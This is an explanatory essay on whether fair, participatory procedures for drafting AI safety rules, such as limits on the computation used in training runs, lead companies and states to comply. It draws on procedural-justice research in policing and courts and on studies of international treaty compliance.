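# Procedural legitimacy and compliance with AI safety regimes

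## The argument that fair procedures lead to compliance

Procedural legitimacy is the standing a rule gains from how its makers arrived at it, rather than from what it contains or who will punish a breach. Lawyers, political scientists and psychologists have long studied it in courts, trade bodies and environmental treaties. Now that governments have begun to write rules for advanced artificial intelligence, many people argue that AI companies and states will comply better with limits on dangerous systems if they consider the process of setting those limits fair.

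Suppose a rule forbids developers from training an AI model, or building it from data, with more than a fixed amount of computation unless outside inspectors have approved the training run. In one version, the companies and governments bound by the rule spend two years drafting it. Each can propose wording, a neutral chair runs the sessions, and the drafters give written reasons when they reject a proposal. In the other version, a few governments that control most of the world's advanced chips write the same text in a month, with the same threshold, inspections and penalties, and tell everyone else to accept it or lose their chip supply. Which version would companies and governments comply with better over the next ten years?

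Supporters of fair procedure pick the first, arguing that people who had a say feel bound by the result even when no one is inspecting them. A sceptic might reply that the threat to the chip supply would maintain the second limit well enough, and that two years is a long time in AI. The sceptic might also doubt that the two texts would ever match, since developers who took part in the negotiations would probably have bargained the threshold upward.

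In late 2026 the phrase "AI safety regime" covers arrangements that differ widely in how binding they are. The European Union's AI Act is law, and developers of general-purpose models may sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with it. Some arrangements are voluntary pledges, such as the White House accord that six technology companies signed to "self-police" their AI development, as the Associated Press reported in September 2026. Treaties that would cap the most capable systems exist only as proposals. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 2023 survey that mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions. Agreements among states are mostly soft law, meaning commitments without legal force, and Natorski observes that only a few states participate continuously in the most significant of these efforts.

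### Terms

Procedural fairness is the fairness of how authorities make and apply a rule. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, the Yale psychologist Tom Tyler divides people's judgments of it into the fairness of the decision-making (whether they had a voice and the decision-maker was neutral) and the fairness of the treatment (whether the authority showed respect and earned trust). Explaining the reasons for a decision is also part of procedural fairness. A regulator that reads every company's comments on a reporting deadline and explains why it rejected some of them has acted fairly in this sense, even if the deadline is harsh.

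Distributive fairness concerns who bears the costs of a rule and who receives its benefits. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) gives the example of a regime against air pollution, where people care both whether it cleans the air and whether it spreads the cost fairly. Fair procedures do not guarantee a fair distribution, since a patient consultation may still end in a rule that puts nearly all the expense on small developers. Nor are they necessary for one, because a dictated rule may happen to share the expense evenly.

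Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among those bound by a rule, that its maker has the right to make it and that they ought to obey. Buchanan and Keohane say that an institution has moral (their word is "normative") legitimacy if it has the right to rule, and sociological legitimacy if people widely believe that it does. Critics and defenders of the World Trade Organization who dispute its legitimacy are arguing about whether it has that right, while a pollster who counts how many people accept the right is measuring the belief. Thomas (2013), writing on international law, adds a legal sense, which can also differ widely from the belief, since a treaty may be valid in law and bitterly resented. Only the belief matters to the argument about compliance. The political scientist Ian Hurd stresses in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999) that calling a rule legitimate in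 some actor's eyes does not show an outsider whether the rule is just.

Participation means joining an agreement or code, so a company that signs a safety code participates in it whatever it does afterwards. Compliance means behaving as a rule requires, whatever the motive, and it can require little or no change in behaviour. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, describes international whaling quotas that for most of their history roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch. Recorded compliance was nearly perfect but protected almost no whales. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, their pollution fell below the ceilings in many environmental treaties, though no one had done anything to implement the treaties. A rule can also change the behaviour of people who break it. Most drivers exceed speed limits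 by a comfortable margin, yet they probably drive more slowly than they would with no limit.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, define the depth of an agreement as the difference between what it requires of states and what they would have done without it. A cap on training runs at ten times the size of any run developers plan has almost no depth, while a cap at half the size of the largest existing run has a great deal.

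An imposed agreement is a set of limits that a party accepts under military, economic or legal pressure, with little say in the terms. The standard example is the set of restrictions that the victors of the First World War placed on the German army in the Treaty of Versailles.

Defection can take three forms. A state can stay out of an agreement, as the United States did when it signed the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity but did not ratify it. It can break the agreement while remaining a member, as Raustiala notes the Soviet Union did when it systematically falsified its whale-catch data to appear compliant. Or it can withdraw, as Japan did in 2019 when it left the international whaling convention and resumed commercial whaling. The distinction matters in practice because a procedure that persuades more parties to join may not make them honest after they join.

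### Why anyone keeps a rule

Hurd gives three reasons an actor might obey a rule. It may fear punishment (coercion), think the rule serves its interest (self-interest), or believe the rule ought to be obeyed (legitimacy). He treats these as ideal types that seldom occur in pure form.

A developer might keep every training run under the limit for five years because its lawyers fear the fine, because larger runs would be unprofitable, or because it is glad to forgo them as long as its rivals do too. It might also comply because its managers think that the body behind the limit had the right to set it and that a responsible company obeys. An inspector's log would look the same in all these cases. Hurd argues that compliance rates in general cannot show which motive is at work, whether states follow a rule 70 per cent of the time or 98 per cent. Asking leaders about their motives is unreliable,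 since they have reasons to present themselves as good citizens or as hard-headed bargainers. High compliance may also come from a selection effect, in which the parties that join an agreement already meant to do what it requires.

The motives matter because they lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. Where parties comply because they are coerced, Hurd expects heavy spending on surveillance and poor compliance whenever the enforcer isn't watching. Where they comply out of self-interest, they keep recalculating and are ready to leave as soon as an alternative benefits them more. Legitimacy works through what he calls internalization, in which the actor adopts an external standard as part of what it wants, so that obedience becomes a habit and only a breach requires special thought. If a government cut the inspection budget, one would therefore expect the developer that fears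 punishment to start breaking the rules first. If a new technique made very large runs profitable, one would expect the self-interested developer to abandon the limit. A developer that accepts the limit as rightful should keep complying longer in either case, though the theory doesn't guarantee that it would do so forever.

People can still come to accept a rule that was first imposed by force. Hurd grants that many governments whose authority people now accept, perhaps including all modern liberal democracies, began by coercing them. People could in time come to accept a dictated limit on AI training in the same way. Hurd also thinks that legitimacy takes more resources than coercion in the short run but reduces the resources needed for enforcement later, which is a problem for anyone who needs a rule to work quickly.

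### The five premises

The case for fair procedure runs from the drafting of a rule to a safer outcome in five steps:

1. Fair procedures make those whom a rule binds see it as legitimate.
2. Those who see a rule as legitimate comply with it more than interest or fear alone would make them.
3. This holds for states and companies, as well as for individual people.
4. It holds when the stakes are high and cheating is hard to detect.
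5. The gain exceeds what fair procedures cost in time and strictness.

The argument depends on every premise. For example, someone who accepts the first three but rejects the fourth may conclude that fair drafting improves compliance with paperwork and reporting duties but not with the limits that matter most. Premises 3 and 4 are the most disputed, along with premise 2 when an agreement has real depth.

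Premise 1 draws on what Buchanan and Keohane call a content-independent reason, which is a reason to comply with a rule that does not depend on approving of it. A club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules has such a reason to follow even the ones that seem silly. Fair procedure might supply one for AI limits, so that a developer that argued for a higher threshold and lost would still keep to the lower one because it lost fairly. But Hurd notes that the belief that a rule ought to be obeyed can also come from the rule's substance or from the body that issued it. A company could take part in a fair consultation and still think the resulting limit absurd, or it could accept a limit from scientists it trusts without having had any part in drafting it.

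The main theoretical argument for premise 2, from Buchanan and Keohane, is that support based on moral reasons may be more stable than support based on interests or threats, because interests shift with circumstances and threats are not always credible. Tyler makes a stronger claim about individuals. In *Common Law S4 Ep 4*, an episode of the University of Virginia School of Law's podcast, he said that whether people see the law as legitimate matters as much to their everyday obedience as whether they expect to be caught and punished.

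Hurd regards it as incoherent to test the power of legitimacy by looking for an actor that obeys a rule against its own interests, because an actor that has internalized a rule has changed its view of what its interests are. The comparison has to be with what the actor would have wanted if it had never accepted the rule, which nobody observes directly. Downs and colleagues argue that parties keep most treaties with little enforcement because those treaties require only modest changes, and that deeper agreements need heavier punishments. If they are right, the good compliance record of consensual treaties is little evidence that a developer would comply with a limit that would make it lose its lead.

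Premise 3 extends the argument from people to organisations, a step that even sympathetic writers take carefully. Hurd treats states as unitary actors that can "feel" the pull of a legitimate rule, but concedes in a footnote that this assumption is contentious. As recently as 2024, Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk observed in *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?* that scholars had linked legitimacy to compliance within countries but had not systematically studied whether it leads states to comply with international organisations.

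In their own experiment, 978 officials from such organisations each read a description of an invented organisation and judged how far its member states would comply. The descriptions varied in whether all members could take part in decisions or a few powerful members dominated, and in whether the organisation could impose economic sanctions or only name and shame. On a scale from −2 to 2, open decision-making raised expected compliance by about 0.15 points and economic sanctions by about 0.17. Both effects are small and similar in size. The experiment also measured the expectations of well-placed officials rather than states' actual behaviour.

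Weak detection can support either side of the dispute over premise 4. If coercion works only while the enforcer is watching, a sense of obligation should matter most where inspectors see least, and a hidden training run is plausibly such a case. But secrecy also makes cheating less risky, and high stakes make it more tempting. Druckman (2015) offers some encouraging evidence from diplomacy. Talks that respected fair representation, transparency and voluntary decision-making often ended in effective agreements, such as the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, while talks that violated these principles were less likely to produce durable ones.

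The evidence from arms control is more mixed. *Bargaining over Weapons*, a statistical study of twenty negotiations, found a strong link between procedural fairness and effectiveness in talks between two parties but none in talks among many. About half of the two-party cases accounted for most of the effect. The study measured how successful the negotiations were, not whether the parties later kept their word. Taken at face value, the results suggest that fair procedures would help a bargain between Washington and Beijing more than a global treaty.

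Premise 5 requires weighing the drawbacks of a fairly drafted rule against those of a dictated one. Fair drafting takes time and may produce a weaker rule. Raustiala explains that international rules need the consent of the states they bind, and that governments can secure their own compliance by setting a standard they can easily meet. Such a limit might achieve perfect compliance without restricting any dangerous training run. A dictated limit could be stricter and take effect sooner, but still protect people less over ten years if the parties evade it or withdraw. Which loss is larger depends on how fast the danger grows and how many parties would defect, and people who accept the rest of the argument can disagree widely about both.

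## Procedural justice and obedience to law among individuals

Researchers first tested the link between fairness and obedience on individuals, in mock courtrooms and later at police stops. Psychologists and criminologists usually call procedural fairness "procedural justice", and they have studied it far more among defendants, drivers, prisoners and taxpayers than among companies or governments. Premises 1 and 2 have been tested most thoroughly in this research on individuals.

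### Mock trials and a survey in Chicago

In the early 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker staged mock trials at the University of North Carolina. In one experiment, students played rival companies in a business game, and the experimenters put one side on trial for cheating. Some defendants had a lawyer who argued only for them, as in American courts. Others had a single lawyer who worked for the court and presented both sides' cases, which is closer to the practice in much of continental Europe. The experimenters also varied the verdict. Students with their own lawyer rated the trial as fairer and were more satisfied with it, whether they won or lost.

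Thibaut and Walker explained the result in *Procedural Justice* (1975) by distinguishing two kinds of control. Decision control is the power to settle the dispute, and process control is the power to choose what evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. They argued that people will let someone else decide if they can still present their own case. But the experiments measured how people felt about a procedure, not whether they complied with the law, because participants in the mock trials had no law to obey afterwards.

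Tyler applied the question to everyday lawbreaking. In 1984 his interviewers telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents, and they spoke to 804 of them again a year later. They asked how often people sped, parked illegally, drove drunk, littered, disturbed their neighbours with noise or stole small items from shops. They also asked whether people expected to be caught, thought these acts were wrong, felt obliged to obey the law, and supported the police and courts.

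In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler reported that people who saw the authorities as legitimate broke the law less often, even after he controlled for fear of punishment. People's own sense of right and wrong predicted compliance better than legitimacy did. Among residents who had recently dealt with the police or a court, the fairness of the procedure affected their view of the authorities more than getting the result they wanted. The study relied on people's own accounts of mostly minor offences, so it is weaker evidence about serious ones.

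### Why fair treatment might work

One explanation is that voice gives people influence. People who care about a decision but cannot make it themselves value the chance to put facts in front of whoever will. If influence were the only reason, people would not value speaking once the decision was final. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in 1990 by setting students a work target. Some students could comment before the experimenter fixed the target, some could comment only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some could not comment at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it fairer than those who never spoke, so influence can't explain all of the effect.

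Lind and Tyler offered another explanation in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). People draw part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, and a police officer or judge represents such a group. They judge from how respectfully the official treats them whether the group values them. Feeling valued strengthens their attachment to the group, and they then adopt its rules as their own. If this is right, fair treatment should increase compliance most among people who already see the authority as representing their own group, and it might have little effect on a company that regards a foreign regulator as an outsider.

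Some of the experimental evidence is unfavourable to this explanation. In *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality*, Pósch (2018) used randomised experiments with online participants in Britain and the United States. He found that fair policing affected perceived legitimacy through people's sense of their own power, not through their identification with a group. This result partly returns the explanation to Thibaut and Walker's idea of control. Pósch also found different effects for two parts of legitimacy: a felt duty to obey affected compliance with the law, while a belief that the police shared one's values affected willingness to help them.

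People also use the fairness of a process to judge an outcome they can't assess directly. Someone who receives a fine or a quota often doesn't know what others received or whether the official had the facts right, but can more easily see how the decision was made. Kees van den Bos, Lind and colleagues tested this in 1997 by telling only some participants what another person had been paid. Having a voice strongly affected participants' satisfaction with their own payment when they didn't know the other person's, and had much less effect when they did. By the same reasoning, a developer that can't see its rivals' terms would judge its own largely by how the negotiations went. Publishing everyone's terms would make developers care less about the procedure and more about how their terms compared.

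### How strong the links are

*Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) is a meta-analysis that pooled 196 correlations from 64 studies, covering 95 separate samples and 112,313 people. The studies dealt with police, courts, prisons and tax offices. Some measured compliance by people's offending and others by what people said they intended to do.

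A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association, and its square gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. The average correlation was 0.47 between perceived fairness and perceived legitimacy (about 22 per cent of the variation), 0.14 between legitimacy and compliance (about 2 per cent), and 0.10 between fairness and compliance (about 1 per cent).

If fairness improves compliance only by making authorities seem legitimate, it should not predict compliance among people who see the authorities as equally legitimate. Walters and Bolger tested this with a path analysis, which estimates the direct link between fairness and compliance while holding legitimacy constant. They ran it on all the samples, then on only those from longitudinal studies, which can measure attitudes before behaviour because they follow the same people over time.

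| Link | Correlation, all studies | Correlation, longitudinal studies | Path, all samples | Path, longitudinal samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and legitimacy | 0.468 | 0.366 | 0.455 | 0.323 |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.140 | 0.225 | 0.115 | 0.215 |
| Fairness and compliance | 0.102 | 0.064 | 0.053 | −0.007 |

In the longitudinal samples, the direct path from fairness to compliance disappeared, while the paths from fairness to legitimacy and from legitimacy to compliance remained, as Tyler's theory predicts. But the combined effect, found by multiplying the two remaining paths, is only about 0.07. A person who rates the authorities one standard deviation fairer than average would comply about 0.07 standard deviations more than average. A gain of that size might be worth having in a city of a million people, but only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and such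 a small average shift would offer little assurance about any one of them.

The longitudinal result also depends on 12 samples, only five of which measured all three variables, and the correlations behind the averages vary widely. In European survey data from 2010, the correlation between the legitimacy of the police and law-abiding behaviour ranged from −0.01 in Ukraine to 0.17 in Spain and Ireland. Among 337 adults in an American study of arrestees, the correlation was 0.77 between perceived fairness and legitimacy, but only 0.05 between legitimacy and behaviour. Among Australian tax offenders, who are perhaps more like regulated companies than street suspects are, the correlation between legitimacy and compliance was 0.22.

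An earlier review, *Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2013), gathered studies of interventions in which police officers deliberately used at least one element of fair treatment when they talked to the public, such as inviting people to take part or showing that they were neutral. On average, the interventions produced statistically significant improvements in perceived fairness, satisfaction, confidence, and compliance and cooperation. Perceived legitimacy also rose, but not significantly.

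This is a problem for the theory, which holds that fair treatment increases compliance by increasing legitimacy. Mazerolle and colleagues note that legitimacy is difficult to measure, which could have hidden a real effect. Walters and Bolger point out that the review combined compliance and cooperation in a single outcome. It therefore can't show whether people broke fewer laws or were only more helpful to the officer who had been polite to them.

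### Whether the cause runs backwards

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that research had not shown that fair treatment by the police makes people obey the law. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), they reviewed the evidence published since and reached much the same view. They found some encouraging signs that training changes officers' attitudes, and that community policing with elements of fair treatment improves citizens' opinions of the police. They remained doubtful about the effect on crime.

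Most of the evidence comes from surveys that ask people about fairness, legitimacy and their own behaviour at a single point in time. These surveys would show the same correlations if the cause ran the other way. People who already respect the police may see an ordinary traffic stop as fair, and people who break the law may call the police unfair to excuse themselves. Another factor, such as upbringing, might also shape all three. Surveys about AI codes would have the same problem, because a company that always meant to comply has good reason to describe the consultation as fair.

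Some direct evidence supports the reverse direction, from legitimacy to perceived fairness. Walters and Bolger describe an earlier study in which Walters followed young men with long records of delinquency. Their belief in the legitimacy of the authorities at 18 predicted how fair they thought the authorities were at 19, but perceived fairness at 18 did not predict legitimacy at 19. Legitimacy also predicted later offending, while perceived fairness did not. Walters suspected that the questions about legitimacy measured a stable attitude towards authority in general. If he is right, part of the link between legitimacy and compliance reflects an attitude that fairer procedures would not change.

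In *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, Trinkner and colleagues (2019) tested the reversal with nearly 400 adolescents in New Hampshire, whose average age was about 18. The participants had answered surveys about the police and their own delinquency up to 31 months earlier. They read a story about a teenager called Edward who asks a police officer for a permit to play music in a park. The officer always refuses, but in some versions he listens to Edward's reasons and in others he cuts him off. The versions also differ in whether the police enforce the rule against everyone or a friend has obtained a permit because his parents know an officer.

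Adolescents who had thought well of the police in the surveys did not rate the officer as fairer, which suggests that prior respect for the police was not driving judgments of fairness. The standardised effect of their earlier views was between −0.01 and 0.03, where 0 means no effect. Listening had an effect of between 0.46 and 0.50, and enforcing the rule evenly had an effect of 0.39. Both also made the officer seem more legitimate, though earlier views of the police affected this too. The way the officer behaved clearly changed what readers thought of him, even though Edward lost every time.

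The results for delinquency gave the critics more support. Adolescents who had reported more delinquency rated the officer as less fair in two of the three comparisons, which fits the idea that lawbreakers judge the police harshly. Trinkner and colleagues call their support for reverse causation mixed. They also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't address Nagin and Telep's central complaint, because it didn't measure whether participants later obeyed the law.

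Other experiments have also found that police fairness affects attitudes. *Procedural Justice Training for Police* (Vaughn, Feigenberg and Luben, 2021) describes one in which Maguire and colleagues randomly assigned people to watch videos of traffic stops. Those who saw a fair officer reported more trust in the police and a stronger obligation to obey, while those who saw an unfair officer reported less of both. Random assignment rules out prior respect for the police as the explanation. It is still unclear how long such changes last and whether they affect behavior.

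Nagin and Telep are most sceptical that procedural justice affects compliance when the crime is wrong in itself, such as assault or theft. Many people avoid these crimes for moral reasons whatever they think of the police, and the few who commit them may not care much how officers treat people. A limit on computation is more like a speed limit, because exceeding it is wrong mainly because a rule forbids it. Perceived legitimacy may affect compliance more with rules of this kind, though the studies of policing don't establish whether it does.

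### Trials with police officers

The most direct way to test the theory is to train randomly chosen officers to behave more fairly and see what changes. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, did this on 120 high-crime residential street segments ("hot spots") in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly divided the streets and 28 officers between two groups. Officers in one group had five days of training in procedural justice, while the others had half a day on hot-spot policing. Both groups then patrolled their streets for nine months.

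Observers who didn't know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts. They scored the trained officers as fairer by 0.39 of a standard deviation, a small to moderate difference, and saw less disrespect from them. The trained officers also made over 60 per cent fewer arrests. Recorded crime fell by 14 per cent on their streets relative to the other officers' streets. Calls from residents reporting crime fell by about 9 per cent, and there was a 10 per cent difference in recorded crime after the trial ended, but either result could have been due to chance.

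Surveys of residents before and after the trial had mixed results. People on the streets with trained officers were less likely to think that the police harassed residents or used too much force, but they did not differ significantly in how fair or legitimate they thought the police were. Weisburd and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the standard account that fair treatment raises legitimacy, which then reduces crime. They suggest that residents may have noticed little change overall because other officers kept answering emergency calls on the same streets. The trained officers supplied only about half to three-fifths of the police time there.

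The fall in recorded crime is also hard to interpret. Crime only enters the police figures when an officer writes a report, and arrests produce reports, so fewer arrests could reduce the count without any change in behaviour. Weisburd and colleagues reply that the fall was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests in either group. The policing that residents received was also milder as well as more polite. Someone whom an officer treats with respect and then lets go has had both a fairer procedure and a better outcome, and the trial can't separate their effects.

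In *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, Thacher (2019) argues that researchers have given outcomes too little attention. He cites surveys in Milwaukee, where support for the police among people stopped by officers varied substantially with whether they were ticketed or searched. He accepts that three decades of research link perceived fairness to perceived legitimacy, but finds little evidence that efforts to make policing fairer will greatly increase public cooperation, or that fair procedure matters more than a fair outcome.

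Thacher also worries about what fair procedure can be used to justify. In Chicago, Superintendent Garry McCarthy had thousands of officers trained in procedural justice while recorded street stops roughly tripled. The idea was that a respectful explanation would make the stops acceptable. A well-run consultation on AI could likewise lead people to accept a limit that protects nobody.

Results from other trials are uneven. Vaughn and colleagues review two randomised trials in which officers followed a short, courteous script at traffic stops or similar encounters. The script improved people's views of the encounter in both trials, but improved their views of the police in general in only one. Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford reported in 2015 that a similar trial in Scotland backfired, leaving drivers with less trust in the officers who had stopped them. Pósch, who later reanalysed the trial,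 treats it as a failure of implementation. That reading is plausible, and it suggests that instructing officers to be fair may not lead people to feel fairly treated.

Vaughn and colleagues discuss three studies of broader training that recorded what happened between police and citizens. One reported fewer complaints and less use of force, another reported fewer arrests, and the third found no large or significant fall in force. George Wood and colleagues, who conducted the first study with officers in Chicago, later discovered that a statistical problem had inflated their estimates. Their corrected analysis found suggestive evidence of less force and no significant effect on complaints.

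It seems safe to assume that fair treatment usually improves people's opinion of the official they deal with, and that perceived fairness and legitimacy are correlated. It is much less safe to assume that a fair encounter will change their view of the whole institution or lead them to break fewer rules. Nearly all of these studies also concern how officials apply existing laws. A driver at a roadside check had no say in the law and talks to the officer for only a few minutes. A company that had spent two years negotiating an AI limit would know the body behind it far better and would have had some influence on the text, so the effect could be larger. But the company would also have to consider its shareholders and competitors, which could weaken the effect.

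## Whether a government can respond to fairness

The person who experiences a fair procedure on a state's behalf may not be the one who decides whether the state complies, whereas a driver who has had a polite conversation with a police officer later decides for themselves whether to speed. A diplomat may come home from two years of talks satisfied that everyone listened, but a defence minister who has never met her may decide eight years later whether to keep or break the treaty. By then the governing party may have changed twice, and lawyers, generals and budget officials will all have had their say. The state itself has no feelings that a fair procedure could win over. In *Justice, Fairness and Negotiation*, Albin warns that researchers can't simply assume that findings from social psychology apply to negotiations among states.

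Fairness could still affect what a government does if it affects the people who decide for it, or the people they answer to. Leaders may have their own sense of fairness. Officials may come to treat following a rule as part of their job. Courts and voters may press a government to keep an agreement they consider legitimate, and other governments may think worse of a state that breaks one. A country may have one of these four routes without the others, because they depend on different conditions.

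The best-known theory of why states feel bound by rules comes from the international lawyer Thomas Franck. In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), he asked why powerful states keep rules that nobody can force on them. He argued that a rule exerts a "compliance pull" on governments that believe it came about through the right process. The pull is stronger when the rule is clear enough that everyone knows what it requires, carries recognised marks of authority, treats like cases alike, and fits the wider body of rules about how states make law.

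Tokhi and colleagues report that scholars have since emphasised fair procedures as the main component of a rule's pull toward compliance. But none of Franck's four properties requires that the state bound by a rule helped to make it. A dictated treaty could be clear because it sets an exact limit on computation, while one negotiated by sixty governments might be deliberately vague. The idea of a pull also doesn't explain who inside a government feels it.

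### Leaders

A leader's sense of fairness can affect compliance only if it persists when it conflicts with the national interest, and if the leader or a like-minded successor is in office when the treaty becomes burdensome. The leader must also care about how the treaty was made, not just what each party got from it.

Scholars who model bargaining between states have generally assumed that experienced negotiators are rational and self-interested. *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014) tested this assumption on 102 members of the American policy and business elite, who had an average of 21 years' experience. Sixty-seven had held senior government positions and 27 were senior strategists in companies. They played the ultimatum game for a $100 lottery prize. In this game, one player offers the other a share of the prize, and if the other refuses,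 neither gets anything. A purely self-interested player would accept a single dollar.

On average, the elites offered $43 and refused to take less than $31. Among 132 university students who played the same game, the figures were $39 and $25. Elites with more experience demanded more. The elites were more patient than the students and better at strategic reasoning, but both traits were associated with lower demands, so neither explains why the elites demanded more than the students.

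The game measured how people felt about shares and gave them no procedure to judge. LeVeck and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject low offers for reasons other than fairness, such as spite or habits learned from past bargaining. They suggest that this tendency to reject low offers helps explain why poorer countries have turned down climate deals that would have left them better off than no deal. But holding out for more money is also an ordinary bargaining tactic, so the climate talks are weaker evidence than the game.

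Other experiments also suggest that elites make decisions much as everyone else does. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments on political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that other political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions.

But individuals differ a great deal. In *Fair is Fair*, Kertzer and Rathbun (2014) gave laboratory participants nine choices about dividing points with a stranger. Choosing 480 points each over 540 for oneself and 280 for the stranger counted as "prosocial", and the researchers classed participants by the majority of their choices. The participants then played a bargaining game in which the stronger position passed from one player to the other after the first round. Prosocial players who gained the stronger position cut their offers by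 3.6 points on average, and more selfish players cut theirs by 4.1, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Differences between individual players accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in whether bargaining failed in the first round.

The historical part of *Fair is Fair* covers diplomacy between Britain, France and Germany after the First World War. Britain's Labour governments generally bargained in a prosocial way, but their finance minister, Philip Snowden, did not. At a 1929 conference on German reparations, he demanded a larger share for Britain and ignored the cabinet's instruction to report back if he met resistance. The prime minister rebuked him by telegram. A treaty that depends on a leader's sense of fairness could work very differently after one such appointment.

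Prosocial negotiators also became as selfish as the others when their partners kept behaving selfishly. This gives some support to the case for fair procedure, since dictated terms might alienate even the leaders most inclined to cooperate. But politicians may apply their sense of fairness selectively. Bailer, Breunig and colleagues had 1,100 sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States play an ultimatum game, and found a strong partisan bias in their bargaining. Politicians who favour their own party at home might well be less fair to a rival power.

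Leaders plausibly turn down deals they find insulting, which affects whether their countries join. There is much less reason to expect them to keep a burdensome treaty because their predecessors had a fair hearing.

### Officials

Harold Koh, a Yale law professor, described a slower process in *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997). Governments, companies and campaign groups deal with each other repeatedly over a rule, and their disputes produce interpretations of what it requires. In time, an interpretation becomes part of a country's own law and official routine, a step Koh calls internalization. Raustiala describes a wider family of theories in which socialisation shapes what states see as their interests.

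An AI treaty might become part of official routine through a licensing form, a team of inspectors in a ministry and a paragraph in a procurement manual. A minister who wanted to exceed the treaty's limit would then have to ask officials to break their own procedures. This would restrain the minister only if the officials had some discretion and enough job security to object. Fair drafting would matter only if officials who took part in it defended the rule more firmly than officials who received it from abroad. That is plausible but uncertain, because Koh's process depends on repeated dealings, and officials could also internalise a dictated rule if they worked with it for long enough.

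An American dispute over the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union illustrates what officials can and can't do. In 1985 the Reagan administration claimed that the treaty allowed testing of some space-based defences that earlier administrations had thought were banned. Senators and several of the treaty's American negotiators objected, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the stricter reading. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty, as the text allowed.

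Officials may also have internalised a more general rule that governments should keep their word. *No False Promises* (Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, 2017) found that American policy elites were less willing to join agreements that their own country might break, and that formal enforcement did not explain their reluctance. But this sense of obligation would presumably improve compliance with any treaty the country had signed, fair or unfair.

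### Courts and voters

A court can make a government keep a treaty only if the treaty has force in domestic law and the government obeys its judges. Even then, how the treaty was negotiated rarely matters. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty obtained by an unlawful threat or use of force is void, but lawyers do not usually extend this rule to economic pressure. A judge would therefore apply a treaty that a government signed to save its chip supply just as they would apply one it negotiated freely.

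Voters are freer than governments to care about the process. *Preferences and Compliance with International Law* (Chilton and Linos) describes theories in which leaders comply with treaties because voters want them to. Trager (2024) argues in *A Preference for War* that leaders who want popular approval adopt the public's concern with fairness, even when it conflicts with material gain. Albin expects a considerable risk that a party will not comply, partly because of domestic pressure, if it sees either the terms or the process as unfair.

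For this to help a fairly made treaty, voters have to know how it was made, care enough to punish a government that breaks it, and prevail over the people who lose from it. Political scientists have argued that international institutions work by mobilising domestic groups that favour compliance. Duck of Minerva (2013), a blog on world politics, reported Stephen Chaudoin's objection, which drew attention to the groups that stand to lose. These groups can organise too. A limit on AI would have wealthy opponents, including chip makers, AI developers and perhaps the armed forces. Most voters would know little about the negotiations.

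This route is also weaker where voters can't remove their government. *Compliance with International Law in a Dynamic Equilibrium* (Dothan, Kovac and Spruk) states that democracies tend to comply with international law when dealing with one another, and that compliance is much less likely when an autocracy is involved. A treaty on the most capable AI systems would need to include China, where voters couldn't remove the government for a breach. Public opinion might still make it hard for the Chinese government to accept dictated terms, because schools there teach the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century as a national humiliation.

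### Standing among other governments

Even a wholly cynical government might respond to fairness if other governments cared about it. Raustiala notes that governments may want a reputation for keeping the law in general, or only for keeping particular commitments, and that compliance now can make their later promises more credible. In Hurd's terms, such a government acts out of self-interest, but it has that interest only because others think the rule is legitimate.

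Fairness makes a difference only if other governments judge the breach of a fair treaty more harshly than the breach of a dictated one. They plausibly would, because a state can excuse breaking dictated terms by saying it never had a real choice, but that excuse is weak if it helped write them. Some future partners, though, may only care whether the state keeps its word under pressure, and they would hold either breach against it. The state must also value other governments' opinion more than what it gains by cheating, and it may not if the gain is a lead in a technology with military uses.

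Governments talk as if fairness affects their relations. *What's Fair in International Politics?* (2020) quotes President Obama's remark that "free riders aggravate me", and his warning to the British prime minister, David Cameron, to pay a fair share of military spending or put the "special relationship" at risk. Such talk may be sincere or just a way to get more money out of an ally. Albin argues that appeals to fairness work as a tactic because people do care about fairness.

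She also describes a widespread view, which she traces back to Plato, that fairness matters between rough equals but hardly at all when one side is much stronger. Equals can't impose their will on each other, so each has to consider what the other will accept. On this view, the United States and China might worry about appearing unfair to each other but pay little attention to what smaller countries think of them.

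### What international officials expect

Some scholars doubt that legitimacy explains much compliance. The sociologist Renate Mayntz wrote in 2010 that "the functional importance of legitimacy is easily overestimated". She pointed out that Max Weber, whose work underlies most theories of legitimacy, never claimed that people comply only if they believe in the legitimacy of an order. Mayntz expected that research into what causes observable compliance would quickly confirm her view.

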